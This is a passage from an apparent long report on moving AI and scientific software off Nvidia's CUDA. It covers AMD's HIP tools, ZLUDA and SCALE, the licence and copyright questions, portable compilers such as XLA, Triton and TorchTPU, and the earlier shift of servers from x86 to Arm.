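In the last row, CUDA's 4 means that at least four blocks should be able to run at once on each of the GPU's processors, while HIP's number counts warps on each execution unit. Four blocks of 256 threads make 1,024 threads, which AMD's conversion formula divides by 128, twice the group size, to get 8. A programmer who overlooks the difference still gets correct answers, but the compiler tunes the kernel for the wrong target. Some constants are riskier to copy unchanged. CUDA's code for ordinary CPU memory is 1, which stands for GPU memory in HIP, so a program that stores the number instead of the constant's name can confuse the two.

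Programmers often use PTX inside kernels where speed matters most, because it gives them direct control of Nvidia's matrix units. Missing libraries are less of a problem than they used to be, because AMD now has counterparts for cuBLAS, cuDNN and most of Nvidia's other main libraries, and hipify can redirect many calls to them. But some of these counterparts have a different design. For example, developers who use CUTLASS, Nvidia's collection of building blocks for matrix kernels, have to rewrite their code to use AMD's rough equivalent, Composable Kernel.

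Tuning the translated code is the largest remaining job. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta and AMD prepared AMD's MI350X for training, using hipify to translate CUDA code and AI agents to repair translations that failed to compile. A fast kernel fetches the data for later stages while it is still calculating the current one. On Nvidia's H100 and B200, kernels do best working four to seven stages ahead, because a special unit moves the data. The MI350X has no such unit and did best with about two stages.

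Sometimes the method has to change too. In one of Meta's kernels, thousands of threads added to one shared counter. The MI350X consists of several smaller chips that must coordinate each addition, and it could be more than ten times slower than the B200 at this kind of work. The engineers changed the kernel so that each block of threads added up its own count first and then updated the shared counter once. In a test where a tenth of the entries needed counting, this cut the time from 9.0 to 2.1 milliseconds. A renaming tool could not have made this improvement, because the original translation was already correct.

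### The upkeep of a copied library

NCCL, Nvidia's library for moving data between GPUs, is open source, so AMD could translate it instead of writing one from scratch. AMD's version, RCCL, keeps the original function names, so a program that calls `ncclAllReduce`, which adds up numbers from every GPU and gives each GPU the total, needs no change.

AMD still had to redesign parts of it. For short messages, NCCL sends data in 128-byte packets that include a small flag, and the receiving GPU detects that the data has arrived by checking for the flag. The MI350X handles memory in 64-byte lines, so it splits such a packet in two. Zhang and colleagues replaced the packet with a 64-byte one containing 56 bytes of data and an 8-byte flag, which doubled the speed of two common operations. With this and other changes, RCCL went from half the speed of NCCL to within 10 to 15 per cent of it.

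A separate copy, or fork, also needs continual upkeep, because whenever Nvidia reorganises NCCL, AMD's engineers have to fit their changes into the new version or do without its improvements. At Nvidia's developer conference in 2025, Shan and colleagues asked whether the company would help AMD adapt to a large upcoming redesign. Nvidia's staff said it would not, and that they took no part in developing AMD's library.

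Nvidia behaved differently with NIXL, a newer open-source library. NIXL moves a model's working memory of a conversation from one machine to another, for example when one group of GPUs processes the prompt and another generates the answer. AMD had been maintaining its own fork, RIXL. At the 2026 conference, NIXL's maintainers, who had already accepted code for Amazon's Trainium, said they would accept AMD's too.

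AMD submitted its first patch on 15 May 2026, and the maintainers merged it on 4 June, after AMD showed that it didn't affect CUDA users. In a later test, NIXL moved data between two AMD machines at 341 gigabits per second without any Nvidia network hardware. AMD has since moved all of RIXL into NIXL and now describes itself as one of the library's maintainers. NIXL's build instructions include a section on ROCm.

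This saves AMD from repeating every change that Nvidia makes. But in July the project's automatic tests still didn't run on an AMD GPU, so a change could break AMD's support without anyone noticing right away. Nvidia probably had its own reasons to agree, since companies that use several kinds of chip are more likely to adopt a library that supports them all, and Nvidia keeps a leading role in developing it.

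### Frontier: when a government pays for the port

The most successful early users of HIP were scientists at American national laboratories. In 2019 the US Department of Energy ordered Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD GPUs, for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Oak Ridge's existing machine, Summit, had more than 27,000 Nvidia GPUs, and scientists had spent years writing CUDA code for it. In May 2022 Frontier became the first computer to pass a billion billion calculations a second on the standard test for ranking supercomputers.

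Oak Ridge chose eight programs for early help and assigned its own specialists to work on them with engineers from AMD and the manufacturer, Cray. The teams had roughly three years, and could practise on smaller machines with earlier AMD chips. The department's wider Exascale Computing Project, which prepared scientific software for this class of computer, cost about $1.8 billion over seven years, though much of that money went to work unrelated to leaving CUDA.

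One of the eight programs was Cholla, which simulates gas in galaxies. Its developers barely edited their CUDA calls and instead wrote a header file that substitutes HIP's names in AMD builds, so the same source code still works on Nvidia's chips. Cholla eventually ran more than ten times as fast on Frontier as it originally had on Summit, but part of the gain came from better algorithms.

COAST, which searches medical literature for hidden links between drugs and diseases, went from 136 million billion calculations a second on Summit to just over a billion billion on Frontier. That is 7.4 times as fast, which matches the ratio between the two machines' scores on the ranking test. HACC, a simulation of the universe that also had CUDA kernels, ran nearly 300 times as fast on Frontier as on Titan, Oak Ridge's Nvidia machine from 2012. Frontier is newer and much larger than the other two machines,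 so these comparisons don't measure how much speed the translation lost, but they show that large CUDA programs could use AMD's chips well after enough work.

The laboratories had several advantages over an ordinary AI company. Frontier had no Nvidia GPUs, and scientists who ported their code got time on the world's fastest computer. Many of their programs stay in use for decades, so one port stays useful for a long time. Some also ran later on other AMD supercomputers, such as LUMI in Finland. The government, rather than each research group, paid for most of the work.

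An AI researcher in 2022 had little to gain from the same work. Every large cloud rented out Nvidia GPUs, the code kept changing as new models came out, and AMD officially supported ROCm on only a few cards. In Arthur's model, a wealthy sponsor can pull users away from the leading technology. The Department of Energy acted as that sponsor, but it paid for scientific programs that few AI users needed.

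### Running CUDA programs without rewriting them

ZLUDA lets a compiled CUDA program run on an AMD GPU without access to the program's source code. It replaces Nvidia's driver library. When the program loads a kernel, ZLUDA compiles the PTX stored in the program into AMD machine code. It also has to redirect calls to cuBLAS and other Nvidia libraries to AMD's equivalents.

ZLUDA's developer, Andrzej Janik, began the project while working at Intel, which lost interest. AMD paid him to adapt it from 2022 but decided it also had no business use for the project, and Janik published the code in February 2024. The Linux news site Phoronix found that Blender, a 3D graphics program, rendered some scenes faster through ZLUDA than through its own HIP version. Nvidia had not caused the project any legal trouble up to then, but that August Janik took the code down because AMD's lawyers said the company's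 earlier permission, given by email, wasn't binding.

Janik restarted the project from an older version later in 2024, with money from a company he didn't name, and concentrated on AI. In late 2025 it could run small language-model programs, but full PyTorch support was still in progress.

In July 2024, the London company Spectral Compute released SCALE, a compiler that works from source code instead. It accepts unmodified CUDA programs, including many PTX instructions, and produces code for AMD's chips, so developers don't have to maintain a separate HIP version. At launch, SCALE had no replacement for cuDNN, which ruled out many neural-network programs.

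Both tools save editing, but they still need fast AMD libraries, and a kernel tuned for Nvidia's chips may still run slowly. PyTorch already has an AMD version, so most AI developers have less need for them. The tools are most useful for programs whose source code isn't available and for companies with many CUDA kernels of their own.

### What Nvidia's licence forbids

Anyone who installs Nvidia's CUDA tools must accept a licence. Under the licence for version 13.3, NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), users may not "reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble" any output of the tools "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". An earlier licence (NVIDIA, 2020) already banned reverse-engineering the tools themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* reports that the rule about output appeared in the licence text installed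 with CUDA 11.6, but not with 11.4 or 11.5. The article names projects like ZLUDA and some Chinese GPU makers as the suspected targets.

The three translation methods differ in how close they come to this ban. hipify works on source code that the programmer owns, and SCALE compiles source code with its own compiler, so neither needs the output of Nvidia's compiler. ZLUDA does, because the PTX in a finished program usually comes from Nvidia's tools. Lawyers could still argue about whether ZLUDA "decompiles" anything. Decompiling normally means working backwards towards the source, but Nvidia designed PTX for a second compiler to translate further and publishes a manual for it.

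Nvidia's licence also lets developers use the tools to write applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". Under a strict reading, this could be a problem for someone who installs CUDA just to run hipify-clang, because the resulting program is meant for AMD chips. hipify-perl avoids this problem because it doesn't need CUDA.

The licence directly binds only the people and companies that accept it, including a company's staff and contractors when they use the tools on its behalf. However, developers who distribute parts of CUDA inside their own applications must give their customers terms consistent with Nvidia's, so a person who has never downloaded CUDA could face a similar restriction in an application's licence.

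Nvidia can end the licence if a user fails to correct a breach within 30 days of a warning, or immediately if the user violates its intellectual property. It can also end the licence if the user takes part in a lawsuit against Nvidia over the tools. The user must then stop using the tools and destroy all copies. For a company that runs most of its work on Nvidia GPUs, losing the licence could cost far more than a translation tool would save, so the clause may deter companies from using one even if Nvidia never sues anyone. No court appears to have published a decision on the clause.

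European law is more favourable to translation tools. The EU's software directive allows the lawful user of a program to decompile it when this is essential for making another program work with it, and contracts cannot remove that right. The exception covers only the information needed for compatibility, so it is uncertain how far it would protect a tool that moves programs to a rival's chip.

### What *Google v. Oracle* settles

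A tool that runs CUDA programs unchanged has to recognise names such as `cudaMalloc` and the order of each function's inputs. Copyright could in theory prevent others from reproducing such an interface. The US Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Google v. Oracle*, which it decided by six votes to two in April 2021.

Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from Oracle's Java programming system into its Android phone software. These lines named and organised the functions that Java programmers used. Google wrote its own code to carry out those functions. The Court ruled that the copying was fair use, an exception to copyright, partly because Google took only what programmers needed to apply their existing skills to a new kind of product.

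The Google v. Oracle decision helps AMD and the makers of translation tools, but it doesn't settle their legal position. The judges assumed, without deciding, that copyright could protect an interface. They also gave weight to the fact that Android phones didn't replace Oracle's product in its own market. AMD's GPUs compete directly with Nvidia's, so a court could see more harm in copying CUDA's interface. AMD may copy less with HIP, which uses different names, whereas ZLUDA and SCALE need CUDA's original names. The decision doesn't permit copying Nvidia's libraries, infringing its patents or breaking a licence.

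A dispute between two makers of statistics software shows how much the last point can matter. World Programming wrote a program that could run customers' existing code for a rival product from SAS Institute. The EU's highest court ruled in 2012 that copyright does not protect a program's functions or its programming language, and World Programming won in Britain. But it lost in the United States over its use of SAS's software under a licence that banned reverse-engineering. In 2017 an appeals court upheld damages of about $79 million, which included an award tripled because of misleading conduct. A company that wants to reproduce CUDA can lower this risk by giving the work only to people who have not accepted Nvidia's licence.

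### Competition inquiries

Authorities in four jurisdictions have looked into Nvidia, but only France's has publicly made CUDA a main concern.

| Authority | Public concern about CUDA | Other subjects | Latest public step |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | The AI industry depends on it | Chip supply, investments in cloud companies | Inquiry almost complete, July 2026 |
| European Union | No formal allegation | Possible bundling of GPUs with network equipment | Informal questions, 2024 |
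| United States | No formal allegation | Pressure on customers, takeovers | Reported inquiries, 2024 to 2026 |
| China | No formal allegation | Conditions of a 2020 takeover | Preliminary finding against Nvidia, September 2025 |

French officials searched Nvidia's local offices in September 2023. In a June 2024 report on generative AI, the competition authority listed the industry's dependence on CUDA among the risks to competition. The report covered the whole market and did not find that Nvidia had broken the law. The authority's separate investigation of Nvidia was nearly finished by July 2026, according to *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026). The authority can impose fines and order a company to change its behaviour.

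The other cases may weaken Nvidia's position without changing CUDA. China's finding concerns promises Nvidia made when it bought the networking company Mellanox. In the United States, officials have asked whether Nvidia's hiring of executives from the chip company Groq was a disguised takeover, according to LeMagIT's *Antitrust : le rapprochement entre Groq et Nvidia remis en question* (2026). The Justice Department is also reportedly examining the $13 billion purchase of Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*. Nvidia may also face a lawsuit over its financing of cloud companies that buy its chips, according to LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026).

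Nvidia responded to the American reports in 2024 by saying that it wins on merit and that customers can choose what suits them best. It told Chinese regulators that it obeys the law in all respects. The merit argument is partly persuasive for CUDA, because competition law doesn't normally punish a company for having better software or more users. An authority would need to show that Nvidia abused its position, and the licence's ban on translation is a more likely target than CUDA's popularity. Removing that ban would help ZLUDA more than HIP, which AMD has developed for ten years without needing Nvidia's permission.

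## From 2017: compilers that let one program run on several chips

AMD's hipify starts from a finished CUDA kernel, in which a programmer has already divided the work among threads to suit Nvidia's chips. Google's XLA compiler, released with TensorFlow in early 2017, starts from the calculation itself. The programmer asks, for example, for a matrix multiplication followed by a softmax, and the compiler works out how to divide the work for whichever chip will run it.

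A shared intermediate code also reduces the number of back ends needed. If three frameworks each supported four kinds of chip separately, engineers would have to write 12 back ends. If all three frameworks translate into one intermediate code, and each chip maker translates that code into its own machine instructions, seven translators are enough. XLA's intermediate code, StableHLO, is also fairly small. It has about 110 operations, compared with about 300 in ATen, PyTorch's set of basic operations, according to *TorchTPU* (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026), a talk by engineers from Meta and Google.

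### Matrix multiplication and softmax in XLA

In JAX, a framework that Google published in 2018, the program is very short:

```
@jax.jit
def f(a, b):
    return jax.nn.softmax(a @ b)
```

The first time someone calls `f`, JAX runs it with placeholders that have a size and number format but no values, and records each operation. The record lists one multiplication and five softmax steps: finding the largest number in each row, subtracting it from each number in the row, taking exponentials, adding up each row, and dividing each number by its row's total.

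Five kernels for the softmax would spend most of their time moving data. If the matrices are 4,096 by 4,096 in a two-byte format, their product takes 34 megabytes. The five kernels would read that much data five times and write it three times, for a total of about 270 megabytes. A compiler can fuse them into one kernel that reads each row once, does all the arithmetic on the chip and writes the answer, which moves only 67 megabytes. Framework developers had already written fused softmax kernels by hand, but nobody can write one for every combination of operations researchers might try.

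Up to this point nothing depends on the chip. XLA's back end for TPUs then cuts the matrices to fit the TPU's matrix unit, pads any that don't fit and schedules when data is copied. Its back end for Nvidia GPUs can generate a kernel for the multiplication or call Nvidia's cuBLAS library, and it can time both to find the faster one. A JAX program with no CUDA in it may therefore still rely on cuBLAS when it runs on an Nvidia chip, though it needs no Nvidia software on a TPU.

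### The same calculation in PyTorch

PyTorch gained a comparable compiler with version 2.0 in March 2023. Users turn it on with `torch.compile`. A component called TorchDynamo records the operations, and another, Inductor, produces the kernels. Inductor fuses the softmax steps and writes them in a language called Triton. It normally leaves a large multiplication to the chip maker's library, which is cuBLAS on Nvidia's GPUs, but with the setting `mode="max-autotune"` it also tries kernels of its own and keeps the fastest.

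Philippe Tillet began Triton as a doctoral student at Harvard, and OpenAI released it in 2021, at first only for Nvidia's GPUs. AMD and Intel have since added back ends. A simple softmax kernel in Triton looks like this:

```
@triton.jit
def softmax(out, x, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    row = tl.program_id(0)
    cols = tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    v = tl.load(x + row * n + cols, mask=cols < n, other=-float("inf"))
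    e = tl.exp(v - tl.max(v, axis=0))
    tl.store(out + row * n + cols, e / tl.sum(e, axis=0), mask=cols < n)
```

Each copy of this kernel handles one row, and the code never refers to threads. The compiler divides the row among threads and generates the rounds in which they combine their numbers for `tl.max` and `tl.sum`. Combining the numbers within a group of threads takes five rounds on an Nvidia chip and six on AMD's MI300X. The programmer can't make the mistake in llama.cpp's loop, because the size of the group never appears in the source code.

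Neither compiler would normally merge this softmax with the multiplication before it, because softmax needs a complete row of the product. People, rather than a compiler, found the running-total method that FlashAttention uses to avoid needing the whole row at once.

### What a tile is, and who chooses its size

A tile is a rectangular piece of an array that a kernel loads and processes as a unit. In the softmax kernel it is a whole row. In a matrix multiplication it is usually a block of the result, and its best size depends on the chip.

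A kernel might compute the 4,096 by 4,096 product in tiles of 128 by 128, working through the inputs 64 columns or rows at a time. Each step would load 32 kilobytes and perform 64 multiplications for each number loaded. Tiles of 64 by 64 would reuse each number half as often, allowing only 32 multiplications per number loaded, so the chip would have to fetch twice as much data for the same work.

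Larger tiles seem better until they no longer fit in the chip's fast memory. If the kernel keeps four steps' worth of data on the chip to avoid waiting, it needs 128 kilobytes of this memory. Each processor on Nvidia's H100 has 228 kilobytes, but each on AMD's MI300X has only 64.

The number of tiles, 1,024 for this product, matters too. If each processor works on one tile at a time, the H100's 132 processors finish in eight rounds and are busy 97 per cent of the time. The MI300X's 304 processors need four rounds, but most are idle in the last one, so they are busy only 84 per cent of the time. A tile size that suits Nvidia's chip very well therefore leaves about a sixth of AMD's processing capacity unused.

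| Decision | CUDA | Triton | Helion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a tile | Programmer | Programmer lists candidates, and a tuner times them | Tuner |
| Which thread handles which number | Programmer | Compiler | Compiler |
| When to copy data to fast memory | Programmer | Compiler, guided by a setting | Compiler, guided by the tuner |

Helion is a newer language from PyTorch's developers. A kernel that adds two lists, from the talk by van Greunen and colleagues, has this loop at its centre:

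```
for tile in hl.tile(x.shape[0]):
    out[tile] = x[tile] + y[tile]
```

The programmer says only that there are tiles. Helion tries different sizes on the actual chip and keeps the fastest.

### How much moved in 2023

*The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) measured how portable the main frameworks were. Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, was a co-author. For each framework, the team took the 20 functions that appeared most often in a large collection of Python files, plus five random functions from each tenth of the frequency ranking. After dropping duplicates and functions they couldn't test, they had 63 from PyTorch, 65 from TensorFlow and 63 from JAX. They adapted the frameworks' own tests and ran them on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a Google TPU v3-8.

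| Framework | Functions that failed wholly or partly on the GPU | On the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Popular functions did no better. Of PyTorch's 20 most common, 46 per cent failed at least partly on the TPU. Functions that did work were usually slow, and 81 per cent of those in PyTorch took more than ten times as long on the TPU as on the GPU. Sorting a small array with `torch.argsort` took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and almost a second on the TPU. In JAX, by contrast, 92 per cent of the functions ran faster on the TPU.

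The slowdowns are a poor guide to real training. Each test was a tiny job, so fixed overheads such as compiling a kernel or moving data to the chip could take much longer than the arithmetic, whereas a training run spreads them over weeks. The failure rates are more informative, but they include functions that failed only some of their tests. About a fifth of PyTorch's and TensorFlow's failures on the TPU came from its less precise number format, which can make a test fail even though the function runs. With only 63 functions, chance alone could move PyTorch's 44 per cent by about 12 points either way. The study included no AMD chips, so it doesn't show how well code moved from one maker's GPUs to another's.

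JAX's result shows that a framework could already run on both companies' chips with few failures if its developers had built it around a compiler from the beginning. PyTorch's developers hadn't, and Mince and colleagues attribute its poor result to XLA support that was added later in a separate library. They tested PyTorch 1.12, released in 2022, before `torch.compile`, and Google has since replaced the separate library.

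### Native PyTorch on Google's and Amazon's chips

The old library, PyTorch/XLA, collected operations without running them until the program needed a result, and then compiled the whole batch. According to *Introducing TorchTPU* (The TorchTPU Team, 2026), users had to edit their code to mark the parts to compile, compilation was very slow, and the library lagged behind PyTorch's newer methods for spreading work over many chips. The library also required every process in a job to run identical code. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary PyTorch programs often break this rule, for example by having one process do extra logging.

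In mid-2025 Google started again, working with Meta's PyTorch team on TorchTPU. TorchTPU adds the TPU to the table where PyTorch's dispatcher looks up functions, so operations can run one at a time, as they do on a GPU. In principle, the user only has to change `.to("cuda")` to `.to("tpu")`.

By April 2026, 2,968 (69 per cent) of the 4,315 models the team had downloaded from Hugging Face ran this way, according to van Greunen and colleagues. Of the rest, 289 failed because TorchTPU lacked operations they needed, but only 14 operations were missing. Most of the other failures came from the test scripts, the machines or the models themselves. By the time Google released the code on 20 October, the team had checked Hugging Face's 5,000 most downloaded models.

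A model that runs on a TPU may still run slowly. In the April tests, one training step of Google's small Gemma 3 model took 0.64 seconds when the TPU ran one operation at a time, 0.29 seconds when TorchTPU fused operations automatically, and 0.047 seconds with `torch.compile`. The last is nearly 14 times as fast as the first. For training at scale, Google reports using up to 52 per cent of the chips' theoretical arithmetic speed on Qwen3-8B, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). That is a best result on one model, and other users shouldn't expect to match it without tuning.

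Amazon has gone through the same stages. AWS released its first PyTorch package in 2019 and an XLA-based one in 2022. In June 2025 the XLA-based package still supported neither `torch.compile` nor fully sharded training, according to AWS's *PyTorch Neuron (torch-neuronx) release notes* (2025). Meta and Netflix had refused to consider Trainium for training unless it supported fully sharded training. TorchNeuron, which supports both features, entered private beta in December 2025 (AWS, 2025) and public beta on 20 October 2026.

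| | TorchTPU | TorchNeuron |
|---|---|---|
| Status in late October 2026 | Open source, version 0.2.0 | Open source, public beta |
| Chips | Google's TPUs | Trainium2 and Trainium3 only |
| Change in a simple program | `"cuda"` becomes `"tpu"` | `"cuda"` becomes `"neuron"` |
| Compiler underneath | XLA | Amazon's Neuron compiler |
| Languages for custom kernels | Pallas, JAX, Helion | NKI |

The version number comes from Human Coders News' *Google open-source TorchTPU, un back end PyTorch natif pour les TPU* (2026). SemiAnalysis had found that TorchTPU was still in private beta in early September, although some of Google's largest cloud customers were already using it in production.

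Amazon documents several limitations of TorchNeuron. According to AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?*, an operation that Trainium can't run goes to the CPU with a warning, which gives the right answer but requires moving data there and back. Under `torch.compile`, such an operation normally stops compilation instead. Numbers that a program declares as 64-bit floating point run at 32 bits, which leaves about seven reliable decimal digits instead of 16. This would affect few AI models but might affect a scientific simulation. Customers with first-generation Trainium or Inferentia2 machines can't use TorchNeuron, according to PyTorchKR's *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026).

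Both companies have more trouble than Nvidia with inputs that change size. On a GPU, PyTorch first compiles for the exact size of the first input, and if the size later varies, it compiles again for a range of sizes, as PyTorch developer Edward Yang explains on his blog, ezyang (2025). TorchNeuron's compiler needs fixed sizes, so prompts of 700, 900 and 1,300 tokens would mean compiling three times. The usual remedy is to pad each prompt to a standard length, but a 700-token prompt padded to 1,024 tokens is almost one-third filler.

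In April, Google also listed recompilation among the problems it planned to fix, along with slow first runs. By October it had delivered other promised features, including Helion support and links to vLLM. But the TorchTPU Team's announcement lists avoiding recompilation as a goal, not as completed work.

### How Nvidia's habits get into portable code

A compiler can remove every mention of CUDA from a program and still favour Nvidia's chips, because people choose its defaults and most of them had Nvidia chips to test on. In Triton, a kernel uses four warps per tile by default, which means 128 threads on an Nvidia GPU but 256 on AMD's MI300X. Tuning helps only if the candidate settings include a good one for the chip. Someone who tuned only on Nvidia's chips might never try fetching data just two stages ahead, which works best on AMD's MI350X.

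Model designs can also favor particular chips. Van Greunen and colleagues describe an "intrinsic bias" towards GPUs in how researchers design models. Many models split attention into parallel parts, called heads, that are 64 numbers wide. Current TPUs reach full speed at 128 or 256, so a width of 64 leaves much of the matrix unit unused. No compiler can fully fix this, because the width is part of the trained model. The owner would have to change the design and retrain the model, which could cost far more than rewriting a kernel.

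PyTorch has also been adding code for Nvidia's chips beneath its portable interface. PyTorch's slides for an April 2026 conference listed FlashAttention-4 and "CuteDSL in core" among its updates. CuTe DSL is Nvidia's kernel language for Python, and FlashAttention-4 is written in it. The same PyTorch program can run on AMD's chips, but PyTorch has to use different code there, and the program's speed depends on how much work AMD has put into that code.

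Triton doesn't support every accelerator either. Neither TorchTPU nor TorchNeuron uses Inductor or Triton. Basile and colleagues preferred XLA partly because it had years of use on TPUs and could overlap calculation with communication between chips. That was probably the right choice for speed, but a company with its own Triton kernels can move them to AMD's GPUs and has to rewrite them for TPUs. SemiAnalysis' *TorchTPU* describes the kernel layer there as still specific to TPUs. TorchTPU now accepts Helion, which may narrow this gap.

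### Nvidia's tile language

Nvidia introduced its own tile-based system, CUDA Tile, with CUDA 13.1 in December 2025. Programmers can use it from Python through a language called cuTile. As in Triton, they describe operations on tiles, and the compiler assigns the work to threads and matrix units. The program passes through a new intermediate code, Tile IR, which describes operations on tiles, whereas PTX describes instructions for individual threads. At first, CUDA Tile worked only on Blackwell GPUs.

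Jim Keller, a chip designer who runs Nvidia's rival Tenstorrent, suggested soon afterwards that CUDA Tile could make it easier to move programs to other chips. His reasoning is sound as far as the source code goes. A cuTile kernel contains no warp sizes, thread masks or PTX instructions, which are the features hardest for hipify to convert. It also resembles a Triton kernel closely enough to be much easier to translate. Nvidia has published the definition of Tile IR as open source, so a competitor could in principle write a compiler for it.

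On the other side of the argument, the compiler that turns Tile IR into fast machine code is closed and produces code only for Nvidia's GPUs. Many programmers chose Triton because it was easier than CUDA, with portability a secondary benefit, and they can now have the same convenience without leaving CUDA. Nvidia has built a Triton back end that goes through Tile IR, so Triton, though open, can end up depending on Nvidia's closed compiler for its best results. Nvidia's licence probably also restricts translating compiled Tile IR for other chips, as it does with PTX.

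Both arguments can be right, because porting a program and making it fast are separate tasks. CUDA Tile should make it easier to get a correct program running on another chip, but it does nothing to make that program fast there. If Nvidia's compiler improves more quickly than AMD's, the difference in speed could grow. The effect on Nvidia's rivals also depends largely on what cuTile replaces, since it helps them a little if new kernels would otherwise have been written in ordinary CUDA but hurts them if those kernels would have been in Triton.

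### Is a user who never writes CUDA locked in?

Someone who fine-tunes a standard model with Hugging Face's libraries writes no kernels and may never see a CUDA function. Those libraries now treat Trainium as an ordinary device, and thousands of models start on a TPU after a one-word change. Chip makers have paid for this work once for all their customers, so most of these users can switch with little effort. They are hardly locked in, even though cuBLAS sits several layers below their code. They stay with Nvidia for other reasons, such as price, supply or what their cloud provider offers.

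Skeptics of this view point to speed. Engineers at IBM and Meta reported in September 2024 that two language models running entirely on Triton kernels generated text at 76 to 78 per cent of the speed of the usual CUDA kernels, even on Nvidia's own H100. At 77 per cent, a company needs 30 per cent more chips for the same work. Triton has improved since then, but the kernel that Stashuk and colleagues used to beat FlashAttention-4 is tuned for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and someone would have to retune it for AMD's. Trainium needs tuning too. Deepgram, a speech-recognition company, reported its gains on Trainium2 after months of tuning, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026).

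Yang raised a related problem in PyTorch's developer log in July 2026, asking what PyTorch's role is if it only connects kernels that people write in other languages. If a company's speed comes from its own kernels, changing "cuda" to "tpu" moves the PyTorch code that connects them but not the kernels themselves.

Modular, the maker of the Mojo language, is built on the view that compilers shouldn't try to hide these differences. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, founded the company with Tim Davis in 2022. Mojo lets programmers write kernels with full control of the chip and share common code between the versions for Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. The code selects the right version at compile time. Sharing code makes several fast versions of a kernel easier to maintain, but engineers still have to write and tune each one, and a company that adopts Mojo comes to depend on Modular's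 compiler.

The first position describes most users fairly well, and the second describes a large part of the spending, because the companies that buy the most chips also write the most kernels. A company with a few dozen kernels of its own and a moderate computing bill is in the worst position, since it needs the speed but may never earn back the cost of tuning its kernels twice.

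## Arm servers: how a comparable migration went, 2011 to 2026

Intel's Xeon processors long held more than 95 per cent of the market for data-centre CPUs, according to TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance*. Nearly all server software ran on x86, the family of processors that Intel and AMD make, and anyone who wanted to leave had to rebuild and retest that software, much as CUDA users do. In 2026 more than a fifth of new server processors use a different design, which the British company Arm licenses to other chip makers. The change took about fifteen years and failed completely at first, but it required far less rewriting than engineers had feared.

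### Why x86 programs don't run on Arm

An instruction set is the list of commands a processor can carry out, together with the number that stands for each one. To add two whole numbers, an x86 processor might execute the two bytes `01 F0`, while an Arm processor might execute the four-byte instruction `0B010000`. Neither can run the other's code directly, so a compiled x86 program needs a translator to run on Arm, which usually slows it down. Anyone who has the source code can recompile it for Arm instead.

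Most programs compile for Arm without much trouble, but some then run incorrectly. Suppose one thread writes an answer to memory and then sets a flag, while a second thread waits for the flag before reading the answer. An x86 processor makes the two writes visible in that order. An Arm processor may make the flag visible first, so the second thread reads an old answer. The programmer should have added an instruction to enforce the order, but leaving it out never mattered on x86.

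Arithmetic results can also differ, because compilers for Arm often merge a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice. This can change the last digit, so a test that requires an exact match may fail even though the program is correct. A company therefore has to test every program on Arm, including those that compile at the first attempt. Programmers also have to replace any handwritten x86 vector instructions, which work on several numbers at once, with Arm's.

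### Three chip makers give up

Calxeda, a start-up in Texas, made the first serious attempt to build Arm chips for servers. In November 2011, Hewlett-Packard announced an experimental server that used them. The chips drew very little power, but they were 32-bit and could each address only four gigabytes of memory, far too little for many server programs. Calxeda ran out of money in December 2013, before its 64-bit chip was ready.

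AMD announced in 2012 that it would sell 64-bit Arm server chips alongside its x86 ones. Its Arm chip, the Opteron A1100, went on sale in January 2016, well behind schedule. It had eight cores of a type also used in phones. By then AMD was putting most of its effort into a new x86 design, and it soon dropped the Arm chip.

Qualcomm had the best hardware of the three. Its 48-core Centriq 2400, released in November 2017, could compete with Intel's chips on many jobs. The internet company Cloudflare was interested. *Call to ARMs*, USENIX's summary of a talk by a Cloudflare engineer, reports that early tests were promising and that the Meltdown and Spectre processor security flaws gave the company more reason to want a second kind of CPU. But Qualcomm was cutting costs, and it largely abandoned the server business in 2018.

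Customers had been right to hesitate, because porting software takes years to be worth the effort and none of these suppliers lasted that long. AMD's early GPU customers had the same problem because the company kept replacing its programming tools.

### Torvalds: people deploy on what they have at home

In February 2019, just after Arm announced a new server design, Linus Torvalds, who created the core of the Linux operating system that most servers use, argued that Arm processors would not take over the server market. He thought programmers want to deploy on the kind of machine they work on because they can then run exactly what they have tested, so he expected them to pay extra for x86 hosting, according to The Register's *Linus Torvalds pulls pin, tosses in grenade* (2019).

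He explained the rise of x86 the same way. Thousands of small companies put a minor job on a cheap PC, and as the job grew, the PC became a proper server. Eventually they paid a cloud company to run it, still on x86. OSnews' *Linus on why x86 won for servers* quotes him as saying that this was "not about 'x86' per se". His explanation also applies to CUDA, since a student with a gaming card could test code at home that would later run on rented data-centre GPUs.

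Salvatore Sanfilippo, who wrote the database Redis, replied that most developers don't care whether the two processors match, and that supporting Arm in Redis had been fairly simple. The blogger suihkulokki (2019) pointed out that most programmers already wrote code on Macs and Windows PCs, used cloud services to build and test it, and deployed it on Linux.

Nestor (2015) reported in *Linus Torvalds Wants to See a Real ARM Computer* that Torvalds had asked for a proper Arm computer to develop on as early as 2015. In 2019 he also hedged, saying that he would wait until people could get such hardware and that Arm might surprise him.

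### Amazon makes its own processor

Amazon had already introduced Graviton, an Arm processor designed by its Annapurna Labs team, in November 2018. The first version was modest. Graviton2, which became generally available in May 2020, had 64 cores. Amazon claimed it delivered up to 40 per cent better performance for the money than comparable x86 machines.

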